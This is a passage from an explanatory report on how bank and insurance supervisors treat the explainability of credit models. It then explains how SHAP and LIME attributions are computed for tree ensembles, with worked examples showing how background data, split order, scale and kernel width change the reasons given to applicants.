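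The framework is not binding on banks either. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework covers explanations only briefly. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when classifying the risk of an AI use, along with whether a decision can be reversed, how it affects customers and how independently the system acts. The OCC also warns that complexity and opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. Neither point requires explanations to be stable or of a particular kind.

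Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on November 23. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group said the OCC had not addressed the risk that AI models reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, its director of AI, innovation and economic opportunity, asked how a bank that cannot explain a refusal can claim its processes are credible. His colleague Phillip Basil said the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The article contains no response from the OCC.

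Basil's charge of inconsistency has some basis. The OCC tells examiners that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI, meaning a statement of how much AI risk they will accept. Yet in Morrison Foerster's summary of the governance component, the board and senior management "may establish an SI risk appetite". The two statements are compatible because both leave the choice to the bank, but an examiner could easily be unsure which practice the OCC prefers. The same component gives boards a role in overseeing AI, although optional wording is weaker than a statement that they are responsible.

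LeFlore's objection applies more strongly to the April guidance. SR 26-2 covers the tree ensembles that banks use to refuse applicants, but it does not discuss reasons for refusal. The withdrawn 1997 guidance at least told banks to ensure that their scoring models complied with fair-lending rules. Those rules and the duty to send adverse action notices still apply. The OCC acknowledges in the new framework that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. But the agencies' guidance on credit models has said less about applicants since April. Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

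### Capital models in the European Union

European supervisors have more power over explanations when a bank uses its probability of default (PD) estimates to calculate capital. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a lower PD generally lets the bank hold less capital against a loan, so the bank gains from a model that underestimates risk. The bank needs its supervisor's permission before using an IRB model. The requirements for these models are law, and a bank that fails to meet them can lose that permission.

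The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, already warned in 2001, as it prepared to allow internal ratings, that a "black box" that staff do not understand well gives no confidence in the ratings or the default probabilities. The internal ratings-based (IRB) rules also require estimates to be plausible and intuitive. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the two Dutch financial supervisors pointed out in 2024 that AI models may not meet this requirement, because they sometimes produce unintuitive results that still predict losses better than traditional models do.

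The requirement applies to estimates, so it only implies a need for stable explanations. Suppose an ensemble gives customers with very large savings a higher PD than those with moderate savings. To keep this result, the bank has to argue that it reflects how its customers behave. That argument would be fairly strong if the same pattern appeared in the explanations each time the bank retrained the model on a different sample of loans. If the pattern appeared only some of the time, the model could be fitting a few unusual customers, and the argument would be weak.

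The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates banking rules across the EU, published a non-binding follow-up report on machine learning in August 2023. The EBA recognised that more complex models may perform better but are harder to explain, and recommended that banks avoid unnecessary complexity. The banks it surveyed used several explanation methods, including counterfactuals.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, publishes a guide to internal models that explains how it applies the capital rules. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues left the guide out of their comparison because they regarded it as a restatement of international standards. When the ECB revised the guide in July 2025, it added that it expects banks to be able to explain machine learning models adequately, and expects the models to perform well enough to justify their complexity.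 The guide is not law, but a bank that needs the ECB's permission has a strong reason to follow it.

Banks could find it hard to meet the requirement to justify complexity for some tree ensembles. At Sparebanken Møre, for example, LightGBM barely improved on logistic regression, so a supervisor could reasonably ask why the bank needs hundreds of trees.

### Other countries and insurers

Outside the United States and the EU, the main texts differ in status and in whom they are meant to protect. The last column of this table lists what each authority expects, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

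| Authority and text | Status | Expectation about explanations |
|---|---|---|
| UK Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), model risk management principles | Published May 2023, in effect since May 2024; supervisory expectations | Lack of explainability makes a model more complex; users should understand its merits and limitations |
| Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), Guideline E-23 | Final version September 2025, in effect from May 2027; supervisory guideline | In the 2023 draft, validators check that the people concerned can understand the model |
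| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), principles for AI and data analytics | Voluntary principles; MAS proposed fuller guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 | Customers should be able to ask about AI decisions, appeal against them and request a review |
| International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), application paper on AI | Published July 2025; advice for supervisors | Insurers should give meaningful explanations of outcomes that affect customers or solvency |

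The PRA's approach affects explanations indirectly, by giving more complex models a higher risk rating and therefore closer scrutiny. A UK bank that can explain its ensemble well so has reason to expect less work later. The PRA defines explainability as how well people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. On that definition, small changes in attributions would hardly matter. A non-technical account would stay the same if a missed payment contributed 1.5 percentage points to the PD on one run and 1.4 on the next, but it would change if missed payments fell from first to fourth in the ranking of factors.

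OSFI's draft came closer to testing the explanation itself, because validators had to judge whether people could understand the model. But an explanation can be easy to understand and still be unstable. A loan officer may find a list of four reasons clear and not know that a second run would have produced a different list.

Of these texts, the IAIS paper comes closest to dealing with unreliable explanations. It suggests that supervisors could allow an insurer to use a complex model on condition that it also uses a tool such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tool's limitations. If the risks are high or the tools have limitations, the insurer could consider a simpler model. The paper does not name instability here, but an explainer whose results change between runs has a limitation. An insurer following this advice would need to test for instability before deciding whether to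 keep the complex model.

The IAIS illustrates SHAP with a message telling a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Percentages like these look precise to customers. If a new set of background data changed them to 30%, 40% and 20%, the premium would be the same, but the customer would have a different idea of how to lower it.

These texts also change quickly. In September 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared six documents, including SR 11-7, the OCC's 2021 handbook and OSFI's draft guideline. Within eight months, US regulators had withdrawn SR 11-7 and the handbook, and OSFI had replaced its draft with a final guideline.

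### What the Financial Stability Institute found

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors. They found that most guidelines were written before advanced AI was common and address explainability only through other requirements. For example, a board has to understand a model to challenge it, and a validator can't judge a model's assumptions if nobody can describe how it works.

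They also found that regulators use the central terms differently. In their own definitions, explainability is the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, such as why it recommended accepting an application. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it reached that output. An interpretable model is also explainable, but the reverse may not be true. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the words almost the other way round, with explainability for how a system made a decision and interpretability for why it did so and what the decision means.

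This confusion makes it unclear what SR 26-2 means by "interpretability measures." In Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' terms, SHAP is a tool for explainability, and interpretability measures might be something stricter, such as limiting the size of the trees. The US agencies more likely had tools such as SHAP in mind, since they offer the measures as a practical alternative to evaluating a model's theory, but a bank can't be certain of this from the text.

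Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also argue that explainability is a matter of degree. A supervisor who asks whether a bank can explain a model will often conclude "yes, to a certain extent", and whether that is enough depends on the use and on who needs the explanation. They list five limitations of post hoc methods. The examples here apply each one to a lender:

| Limitation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
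| Inaccuracy | The explanation does not match how the model reached its decision | LIME blames low income when the ensemble relied on missed payments |
| Instability and sensitivity | Small changes in the input lead to very different explanations | The main reason changes when an applicant's income rises by $50 |
| Inability to generalise | The explanation does not hold for a wider population | A summary based on mortgage customers misdescribes how the model treats renters |
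| No ground truth | There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete | SHAP and LIME disagree, and the validator has no agreed way to choose |
| Misleading interpretations | A false explanation seems plausible | A refusal cites high debt, which sounds reasonable, but debt had little effect on the PD |

Their definition of instability covers only changes in the input, not reruns, retraining or new background data. Instability from these other sources is often more serious for a lender because nothing about the applicant has changed.

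The paper also cites evidence that methods based on altering the input, such as LIME, are less stable than methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Gradient methods are of little help with tree ensembles because the output moves in steps. A tiny change in income, for example, usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. A lender using trees would have to find more stable explanations another way, such as with methods that use the structure of the trees.

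Under most guidelines, a bank rates each model's risk by factors such as its importance, complexity and possible effect on customers, and examines the riskier models more often and more thoroughly. A model that is hard to explain will tend to get a high risk rating if the bank uses it for important decisions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call it somewhat ironic that banks must therefore provide the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

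When a lender chooses between logistic regression and XGBoost for the same credit cards and customers, only the model's complexity differs. The logistic regression gets a moderate rating and XGBoost a high one. A validator can read the logistic regression's weights in an afternoon but must examine more evidence for XGBoost, much of it from explainers with the limitations in the table. SR 26-2 has the same effect, because the agencies treat complexity as a source of risk and expect more rigorous testing for more complex models.

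It makes sense for supervisors to look hardest at the models that people understand least, and the extra work this creates gives lenders a reason to choose a simpler model when the gain in accuracy is small. The difficulty comes when a model is clearly more accurate but the bank can't explain it as well as the supervisor would like.

### Whether accuracy can excuse a weaker explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think supervisors should sometimes accept a complex model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations. They suggest first requiring developers to justify a complex model over a simpler one, for example by comparing the two in scenarios with very different inputs. Supervisors could then grant waivers to models that fall somewhat short but are "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. They argue that banning these models outright could keep banks and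 insurers from using technology that would improve risk management and serve customers better.

A waiver would require the gap in explainability to be limited, and supervisors would consider how risky the model's use is. The bank might have to test frequently whether the model's outputs remain consistent, perhaps with outside testers, and strengthen its data controls and human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers could halt the model in extreme situations. If the model could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to stop using it as soon as someone found a relevant flaw.

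For models that determine capital, the paper proposes a compromise in which supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of loan, or limit how far they reduce a bank's required capital. International rules already contain such a limit, called the output floor. Once it is fully in force, the risk-weighted assets that a bank calculates with its own models can't be less than 72.5% of the amount under the standard method. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With a stricter floor of, say, 85% for complex AI models, it would have to use €85 billion. A stricter floor could reduce the damage from an error hidden in the model, but it would also give the bank less reason to build the model.

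The case for waivers depends on complex models being much more accurate, which is often not true for tree ensembles. Few of the gains over logistic regression described in the previous section would make an ensemble unambiguously and significantly better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge an alternative view, from a 2023 report by OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones. If an interpretable model is as accurate as the ensemble, a bank does not have to give up explainability for accuracy.

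The proposed tests would also miss the problems specific to tree ensembles. Checking that outputs are consistent is useful for a large language model, which can give different answers to the same question. A trained tree ensemble gives the same PD for the same applicant every time, so it would pass a repeatability test even if its explanations changed on every run. A waiver for a tree-based credit model would also need to include tests of the explanations.

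Supporters of strict explainability also object more broadly that good past performance cannot replace understanding. Suppose borrowers with a certain type of account rarely defaulted because a government scheme was supporting them, and a model learned to associate that account type with low risk. The model would pass every accuracy test until the scheme ended. A validator who saw how much weight it gave to the account type could question it earlier. This argument is strong, but it requires a faithful explanation. If the explainer attributed the low PDs to income instead, the validator would have no reason to question the model.

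Supervisors differ on how well a bank must understand a model it buys from another company. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates requires a bank to treat such a model as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. Authorities in the United States, under the 2011 guidance, and in Japan were more lenient and let banks adjust their validation when a vendor withheld information. The difference matters because about half of the firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies supplied them. The effect of the UAE rule depends on how the central bank interprets "fully understood". If it meant being able to follow every tree, few purchased ensembles would meet the standard.

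Supporters of strict explanation requirements also have a legal argument when decisions concern individual applicants. In August 2026, the National Consumer Law Center, a US group that represents low-income consumers, urged Congress to hold creditors accountable for explaining refusals. It noted that federal law already requires lenders to explain adverse credit decisions, including those made with AI (NCLC, 2026). A bank supervisor that relaxes its own guidance on models still can't waive an applicant's legal right to reasons because the model is accurate.

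Complex models also benefit and harm different people. When an ensemble ranks borrowers better, the lender earns more and some creditworthy applicants get loans they would have been refused under a simpler model, so banning complex models would hurt people too. But an applicant who gets a false reason doesn't benefit from the model's average accuracy.

Waivers of the explanation requirement are easier to defend when no customer needs an individual reason. For example, a bank might use an ensemble to decide which existing loans its staff should review first. If the explanations are imperfect, staff can still check each customer's account before acting. A strict requirement is more appropriate when a bank refuses credit, but it must require explanations to be true and repeatable. If supervisors require only an explanation for each decision, a lender can comply by running SHAP or LIME once and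 sending out whatever reasons it produces.

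## Computing SHAP and LIME explanations

SHAP divides the difference between an applicant's probability of default and an average probability of default among the features. LIME estimates how the model's output changes as the features vary around the applicant's values. For a tree ensemble, SHAP's attributions can be exact and identical on every run, while LIME's contain random noise. But even exact SHAP attributions depend on a rule for what the model would predict without a feature, and the two rules in common use can give the same applicant different reasons for refusal.

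### The Shapley formula

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members. To explain a prediction, SHAP treats the features as the members and the prediction as the winnings. The attribution for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every subset S of the other features.

Here n is the number of features and |S| is the number in the subset S. The function v(S) gives the average prediction when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest are absent. The second bracket is the change in that prediction when feature i is added to S. The value of v is the model's average PD when no features are present and the applicant's own PD when all of them are.

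The first bracket is a weight equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i when the features are added one at a time in random order. Suppose there are three features and feature i is missed payments. It comes first in two of the six possible orders, so the empty subset has a weight of 1/3. Only one order runs debt, missed payments, credit history, so the subset containing only debt has a weight of 1/6. The attribution is the feature's average effect over all the orders.

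*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) explains the Shapley formula's properties by comparing attributions to salaries. The salaries must add up to the company's profit (efficiency). Employees who contribute equally to every team earn the same (symmetry), and an employee who never contributes earns nothing (dummy). Someone who works for two companies earns the sum of what each would pay separately (linearity). A rule that attributed every refusal entirely to missed payments would satisfy efficiency but not symmetry. Shapley proved that only his formula has all four properties.

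*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) derives the same formula from a different set of properties that includes consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every subset as before, the feature's attribution can't fall. Some faster methods, such as the Saabas method, lack this property. Saabas considers only the order in which features appear on the applicant's path through the tree, so a feature's attribution can fall even though the model has come to depend on it more.

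The proof of uniqueness applies only for a given v. *SHAP in Practice*, a textbook chapter on credit models, points out that different reasonable choices of v produce different Shapley values for the same model.

### Two ways to fill in absent features

SHAP leaves out a feature, such as income, by averaging the model's predictions over the values an applicant might have had. This is different from treating the feature as a missing value in the data.

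Interventional SHAP combines the applicant's values for the features in S with a background borrower's values for the other features and runs the model on the combination. It repeats this for every background borrower and averages the results. This ignores any correlation between the features in S and the others.

Path-dependent SHAP needs no background data because the model file already contains the share of training loans that went down each branch. When a tree splits on a feature in S, the method follows the applicant's branch. When the feature is not in S, it follows both branches and weights them by those shares.

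*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) calls the path-dependent version the most widely used. Many users may not know which one they are using. According to the SHAP library's documentation, since version 0.47 the default has been interventional if the user supplies background data and path-dependent otherwise. A developer who omits the background data may therefore get different reasons from the same model.

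### An example with two trees

Suppose a lender's model adds the outputs of two trees. Tree 1 gives a PD of 5% to borrowers without a missed payment. If a borrower has missed a payment, it gives 20% when their debt is low and 40% when it is high. Tree 2 adds 5 percentage points for a short credit history.

In the population, 20% of borrowers have a missed payment, and 80% of those have high debt. Half of all borrowers have high debt, and 20% have a short history. The average output of Tree 1 is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 20) = 11.2%. Tree 2 adds an average of 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, so the average PD is 12.2%. An applicant with a missed payment, high debt and a short history has a PD of 40 + 5 = 45%. SHAP divides the 32.8-point difference between the applicant's PD and the average among these three features.

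By linearity, each tree can be explained separately. Tree 2 uses only credit history, which therefore gets 5 − 1 = 4.0 points under both versions. For Tree 1, v has four values:

| Features present | Interventional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Missed payment | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 30 | 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 36 |
| High debt | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 |
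| Both | 40 | 40 |

With two features there are two orders, so every weight is ½. The interventional attributions are:

- Missed payment: ½ × (30 − 11.2) + ½ × (40 − 12) = 9.4 + 14 = 23.4
- High debt: ½ × (12 − 11.2) + ½ × (40 − 30) = 0.4 + 5 = 5.4

The path-dependent attributions are:

- Missed payment: ½ × (36 − 11.2) + ½ × (40 − 12) = 12.4 + 14 = 26.4
- High debt: ½ × (12 − 11.2) + ½ × (40 − 36) = 0.4 + 2 = 2.4

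The complete explanations are:

| Feature | Interventional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 23.4 | 26.4 |
| High debt | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Short credit history | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 32.8 | 32.8 |

Both columns are exact and add up to the correct total. But if the lender gives applicants their two largest reasons, the second reason will be high debt in one column and short credit history in the other.

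The attributions don't show how much the PD would fall if one of the applicant's features changed. If she reduced her debt to the low category, her PD would drop by 20 points, from 45% to 25%, but SHAP attributes only 5.4 points to debt. High debt on its own raises the average PD by only 0.8 points, because most borrowers have no missed payment. The other 4.6 points are half of the interaction between debt and missed payments, which SHAP divides equally between them. Lundberg and colleagues developed SHAP interaction values to report such joint effects separately.

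### Why correlated features change the answer

The two versions differ in only one value of v, the average prediction when just the missed payment is present. The interventional version uses the share of all borrowers who have high debt, 50%, and gets 30%. The path-dependent version uses the share of borrowers with a missed payment who have high debt, 80%, and gets 36%. Half of that 6-point difference shifts between the features, so the path-dependent version attributes 3 points more to the missed payment and 3 points less to debt.

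Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) explain the cause with a similar tree in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*. The proportions stored at a later split describe only the training loans that reached it through the earlier splits. Here the debt split comes after the missed-payment split, and missed payments and high debt are correlated. If borrowers with a missed payment had high debt no more often than anyone else, the stored proportions would be 50:50, and both versions would give 24.0 points to the missed payment and 6.0 to debt.

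Path-dependent SHAP takes correlation into account in only one direction. Among borrowers with high debt, 32% have a missed payment, compared with 20% of all borrowers. A method that took full account of this would use 0.32 × 40 + 0.68 × 5 = 16.2% when only debt is present, and the attributions would be 24.3 for the missed payment and 4.5 for debt. Path-dependent SHAP uses 12% because the missed-payment split is at the top of the tree, where the stored proportions cover all borrowers. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the path dependency problem and attributes it to an implicit assumption that the splitting features are independent of the others.

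The order of the splits therefore affects the path-dependent explanation even when it changes no prediction. Suppose Tree 1 split on debt first and missed payments second, but each borrower's PD stayed the same. The path-dependent value would be 16.2% with only debt present and 30% with only the missed payment present. Debt would receive ½ × (16.2 − 11.2) + ½ × (40 − 30) = 7.5 points, three times as much as before, and the missed payment would receive 21.3. The interventional values would stay at 5.4 and 23.4.

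In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues at the card issuer Discover (2023) showed that path-dependent SHAP ranked the features differently in two trees that compute the same function, for a non-negligible share of cases. They also showed that its values match neither the interventional nor the fully conditional ones, even with very large datasets. Retraining could therefore reverse the order of two reasons a lender gives for a decision, just by changing the order of the splits.

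Interventional SHAP also has a weakness, because it relies on combinations of features that may be rare. Only 4% of borrowers in the example have a missed payment and low debt, but their leaf gets half the weight in the 30% average. If the leaf's PD were 10% instead of 20%, perhaps because it contained few loans, the interventional attribution for debt would rise from 5.4 to 8.1, and the path-dependent one from 2.4 to 3.6.

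*SHAP in Practice* recommends interventional values for reasons sent to applicants, because they are closer to what the model used. That is a good argument when explaining why the model refused a particular person. A researcher studying how debt and missed payments go together among borrowers might prefer fully conditional values. It is harder to find a purpose that path-dependent values suit better than either of these, and their main advantage is that they need no background data.

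### How TreeSHAP avoids enumerating subsets

The 18 features in de Lange and colleagues' LightGBM model have 262,144 possible subsets, and the 87 features in the fraud system described earlier have about 1.5 × 10²⁶. TreeSHAP can avoid evaluating every subset because a tree has few leaves and each leaf depends on few features. Linearity lets TreeSHAP explain each leaf separately and add up the results. By the dummy property, a feature that isn't on the path to a leaf receives zero attribution from that leaf.

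Laberge and Pequignot explain, with proofs, how the interventional version works. It compares the applicant with one background borrower at a time. At each split on the way to a leaf, the branch toward that leaf may be one that both people would take, neither would take, only the applicant would take, or only the background borrower would take. If neither would take the branch at any one of these splits, no combination of their values can reach the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing. The same is true if the path requires the applicant's value of a feature at one split and the background borrower's value of the same feature at another.

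Otherwise, a combination reaches the leaf only if it takes the applicant's value for every feature where only the applicant fits, and the background borrower's value for every feature where only the borrower fits. Exactly one subset of these features does this, so there is no need to try the others. Suppose the leaf's value is c, a features need the applicant's value, and b features need the background borrower's. Each of the a features receives c × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!, and each of the b features receives −c × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!.

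In the example, take a background borrower with no missed payment and low debt. These are the contributions from the leaves of Tree 1:

| Leaf | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, 5% | −5 | 0 |
| Missed payment and low debt, 20% | +10 | −10 |
| Missed payment and high debt, 40% | +20 | +20 |
| Total | 25 | 10 |

The total of 35 is the difference between the applicant's 40% and the background borrower's 5%. Repeating this for each kind of background borrower and averaging gives the interventional attributions again:

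| Background borrower | Share of population | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, low debt | 46% | 25 | 10 |
| No missed payment, high debt | 34% | 35 | 0 |
| Missed payment, low debt | 4% | 0 | 20 |
| Missed payment, high debt | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 23.4 | 5.4 |

The path-dependent algorithm processes all the subsets at once. As it moves down a tree, it records what proportion of subsets would reach each branch. It keeps a separate record for each subset size, because the Shapley weights depend on size. At a leaf, it removes each feature from the record in turn to find that feature's contribution.

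According to Lundberg and colleagues, the work for this version is proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the maximum number of leaves and D the maximum depth. Enumeration would need T × L × M × 2ᴹ for M features. Zhao and Cochran's ensemble has 1,414 trees with up to seven splits on each path, so each tree has at most 128 leaves. This gives about 9 million units of work per applicant, regardless of the number of features. Interventional TreeSHAP needs T × L for each background borrower, or about 18 million units for 100 borrowers.

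Wettenstein and colleagues recently found a faster way to compute path-dependent values. To calculate one feature's value, they assume that every other feature is present with probability p, compute the feature's expected effect, and average that effect over all values of p from 0 to 1. With the interventional numbers from the example, the effect of a missed payment is (1 − p) × 18.8 + p × 28, which averages 23.4. Deeper trees produce more complicated polynomials, but eight well-chosen values of p are enough to calculate their averages to the computer's normal precision.

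On twelve XGBoost benchmarks, this was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the original TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. Wettenstein and colleagues merged the code into XGBoost in 2026, and it is due in the release after version 3.2.0. In a separate test of a related method, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) found that a calculation with eight points differed from an exact one by at most 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is too small to change anyone's main reasons.

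### How much background data to use

Interventional attributions are exact for the background data supplied, but those data are usually a sample. Filom and colleagues show that the mean squared error from sampling is typically inversely proportional to the number of background borrowers, so a lender needs four times as many to halve the typical error. The SHAP documentation recommends using between 100 and 1,000 background records.

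In the two-tree example, debt's attribution of 5.4 has a standard error of about 0.57 with 100 randomly chosen background borrowers and 0.18 with 1,000. History's attribution is 4.0. Roughly 1% of random draws of 100 borrowers would put history ahead of debt, but almost no draws of 1,000 would. Attributions in a real model are often closer than these, so a lender can't assume that 100 borrowers will be enough for a stable ranking.

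A lender should also check how many borrowers the software uses as background data. Nadel and Wettenstein cite a 2021 report in which a user of the SHAP package described a 100-row limit on background data for XGBoost.

Computing time is no longer a good reason to use a small background sample. Nadel and Wettenstein explained about 3 million records of network traffic using nearly 5 million background records and an XGBoost model of 100 trees. Their algorithm took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor, and they estimate that the 2020 algorithm would have taken eight years. Filom and colleagues derived a formula for CatBoost, whose trees use the same split across each level, and it needs no separate background data. Their program uses information from the whole training set to calculate the attributions for every leaf in advance, then looks them up for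 each applicant.

However many rows the lender uses, it still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. SHAP assigns high debt 10 points when the comparison group is borrowers with no missed payment and low debt, but 5.4 when it is the whole population. *SHAP in Practice* advises lenders to choose one comparison group, document it and keep it when they update the model. The choice matters most for refusals, where a lender might compare the applicant with people it approved.

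### Log-odds and probabilities

The two trees above add percentages, but most boosted credit models add log-odds. SHAP explains a model's raw output by default, so for an XGBoost classifier the attributions add up to a difference in log-odds. A random forest from scikit-learn outputs probabilities, so its attributions are already in probability units.

The same change in log-odds can produce very different changes in probability. An increase of 0.7 takes a PD from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to about 50%. Suppose an applicant has a PD of 5.4% and the only background borrower has a PD of 2.25%. Missed payments contribute 0.60 to the log-odds and high credit use contributes 0.30. If missed payments are added first, they raise the PD by 1.8 points. If they are added after credit use, they raise it by 2.3 points. Averaging over both orders gives the exact Shapley values in probability: 2.06 points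 for missed payments and 1.05 for credit use.

Lundberg and colleagues note that there is no simple way to convert log-odds attributions exactly to probabilities. Their approximation works with one background borrower at a time, scaling the attributions so they add up to the difference in probability. Here it gives 2.07 and 1.04, which is very close. Because this method needs background borrowers, the SHAP library offers probability output only with the interventional version.

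Conversion can also change which reason comes first. Suppose an applicant with a PD of 20% is compared with three background borrowers. One differs from her only in having no missed payments and has a PD of 1%. The other two differ only in having low debt and have PDs of 5%. These are the average attributions:

| Scale | Missed payments | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Probability, percentage points | 6.3 | 10.0 |

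Both rankings are correct on their own scales. Missed payments rank first in log-odds because the difference between 1% and 20% is very large on that scale. Debt ranks first in probability because it makes a 15-point difference for each of two borrowers, while missed payments make a 19-point difference for only one.

A lender that converts only the final averages, by scaling them to sum to the total difference of 16.3 points, would get 8.3 for missed payments and 8.0 for debt. These figures would be on the probability scale but keep the log-odds ranking. Some software, such as Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer module*, has a "probability" option that converts log-odds values approximately, by scaling them. Lenders should therefore record both the scale and the conversion method.

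The better scale depends on the purpose. Log-odds match the way the model adds its trees, and the SHAP library can check that the attributions have the right total. Probabilities are easier for a loan officer to understand. Either scale works with the lender's cut-off, because a cut-off of 5% PD and its log-odds equivalent accept and reject the same applicants.

### How LIME works

LIME doesn't use the structure of the trees. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier. For a loan applicant, the procedure is:

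1. Create many copies of the applicant's data with some values changed at random.
2. Run the credit model on each copy to get a PD.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls as its distance from the applicant increases.
4. Fit a linear model with few features to the PDs, so that errors on heavily weighted copies matter most.
5. Report the linear model's coefficients as the attributions.

The linear model g is the one that minimises

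Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²).

The sum runs over the copies z. The credit model's output for a copy is f(z), and d(x, z) is the copy's distance from the applicant x. The kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight π falls with distance. The penalty Ω increases with the linear model's complexity and in practice is often just a limit on the number of features.

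In the two-tree example, suppose LIME switches each of the applicant's three features with a probability of one half, and defines the squared distance as the number of features switched. With so many copies that sampling noise disappears, the coefficients in percentage points are:

| Kernel width | Weight of a copy with one feature switched | Missed payment | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
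| 0.5 | 0.02 | 34.6 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 29.6 | 14.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 26.2 | 11.2 | 5.0 |

High debt adds 20 points to someone's PD if they have a missed payment and nothing if they don't. With a narrow kernel, nearly all the weight goes to copies that still have the missed payment, so debt's coefficient is close to 20. With a wide kernel, copies without the missed payment count for almost as much, and the coefficient falls towards 10. History's coefficient stays the same because its effect doesn't depend on the other features.

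The width can also change the ranking. If a short history added 12 points instead of 5, debt would rank second at a width of 1 and third at a width of 2. No width is correct for every applicant. With a wide kernel, the straight line has to cover a larger part of the model, so it fits less well. At a width of 2, the line gives the applicant a PD of 41.2% instead of 45%.

A very narrow kernel causes a different problem when features such as income are continuous. If the nearest split is at $40,000 and the applicant earns $45,000, most of the copies with significant weight may stay above $40,000. The PD won't change among those copies, so income's coefficient will be close to zero, even though a slightly larger drop in income could lead to a refusal.

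LIME's coefficients are also much larger than the SHAP values for the same applicant. At a width of 1, they add up to 49.2 points, while the applicant's PD is 32.8 points above average. The sum can exceed this difference because LIME estimates how steeply the PD changes near the applicant, whereas SHAP divides the difference among the features. A lender shouldn't treat a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value as measurements of the same quantity.

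### Noise from random copies

LIME could try all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, but real applicants have too many features for that, so each run draws a new random sample of copies. In the example, with a very wide kernel, debt's coefficient is 10. Its standard error is about 1.0 with 100 copies and 0.14 with 5,000.

More features make this worse because most random copies then differ from the applicant in many ways. Suppose LIME switches each of 18 features with a probability of one half and uses a kernel width of 1. A typical copy has nine features switched, which gives it a weight of about 0.0001. A few much closer copies dominate the fit, so 5,000 copies provide only about as much information as 150 equally weighted ones. A wider kernel would use more of the copies but make the explanation less local.

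LIME's limit on the number of features can make a little noise more visible. If LIME keeps five features and the fifth and sixth are almost tied, different runs may keep different ones, so the applicant's fifth reason could change completely even though every coefficient moved only slightly. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines such sources of uncertainty and argues that users should not overlook them.

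### Cost, exactness and repeatability

KernelSHAP is a general version of SHAP for models that TreeSHAP can't handle. It fits a weighted linear model to altered inputs, much as LIME does, but it chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. A combination with s of the n features present has a weight of (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of size s. The result is exact if KernelSHAP evaluates every subset, with the prediction fixed at the average PD when no features are present and at the applicant's PD when all are. In practice, it usually samples the subsets, which adds noise.

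| Method | Work for each applicant | Exactness | Same result when rerun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | One calculation for each tree | Exact for the stored training proportions | Yes |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | One calculation for each tree and background borrower | Exact for the background data supplied | Yes, if the background data stay the same |
| KernelSHAP | Often thousands of model runs or more | Approximate unless it tries every subset | Only if the random draws stay the same |
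| LIME | Often thousands of model runs | A linear approximation near the applicant | Only if the random draws stay the same |

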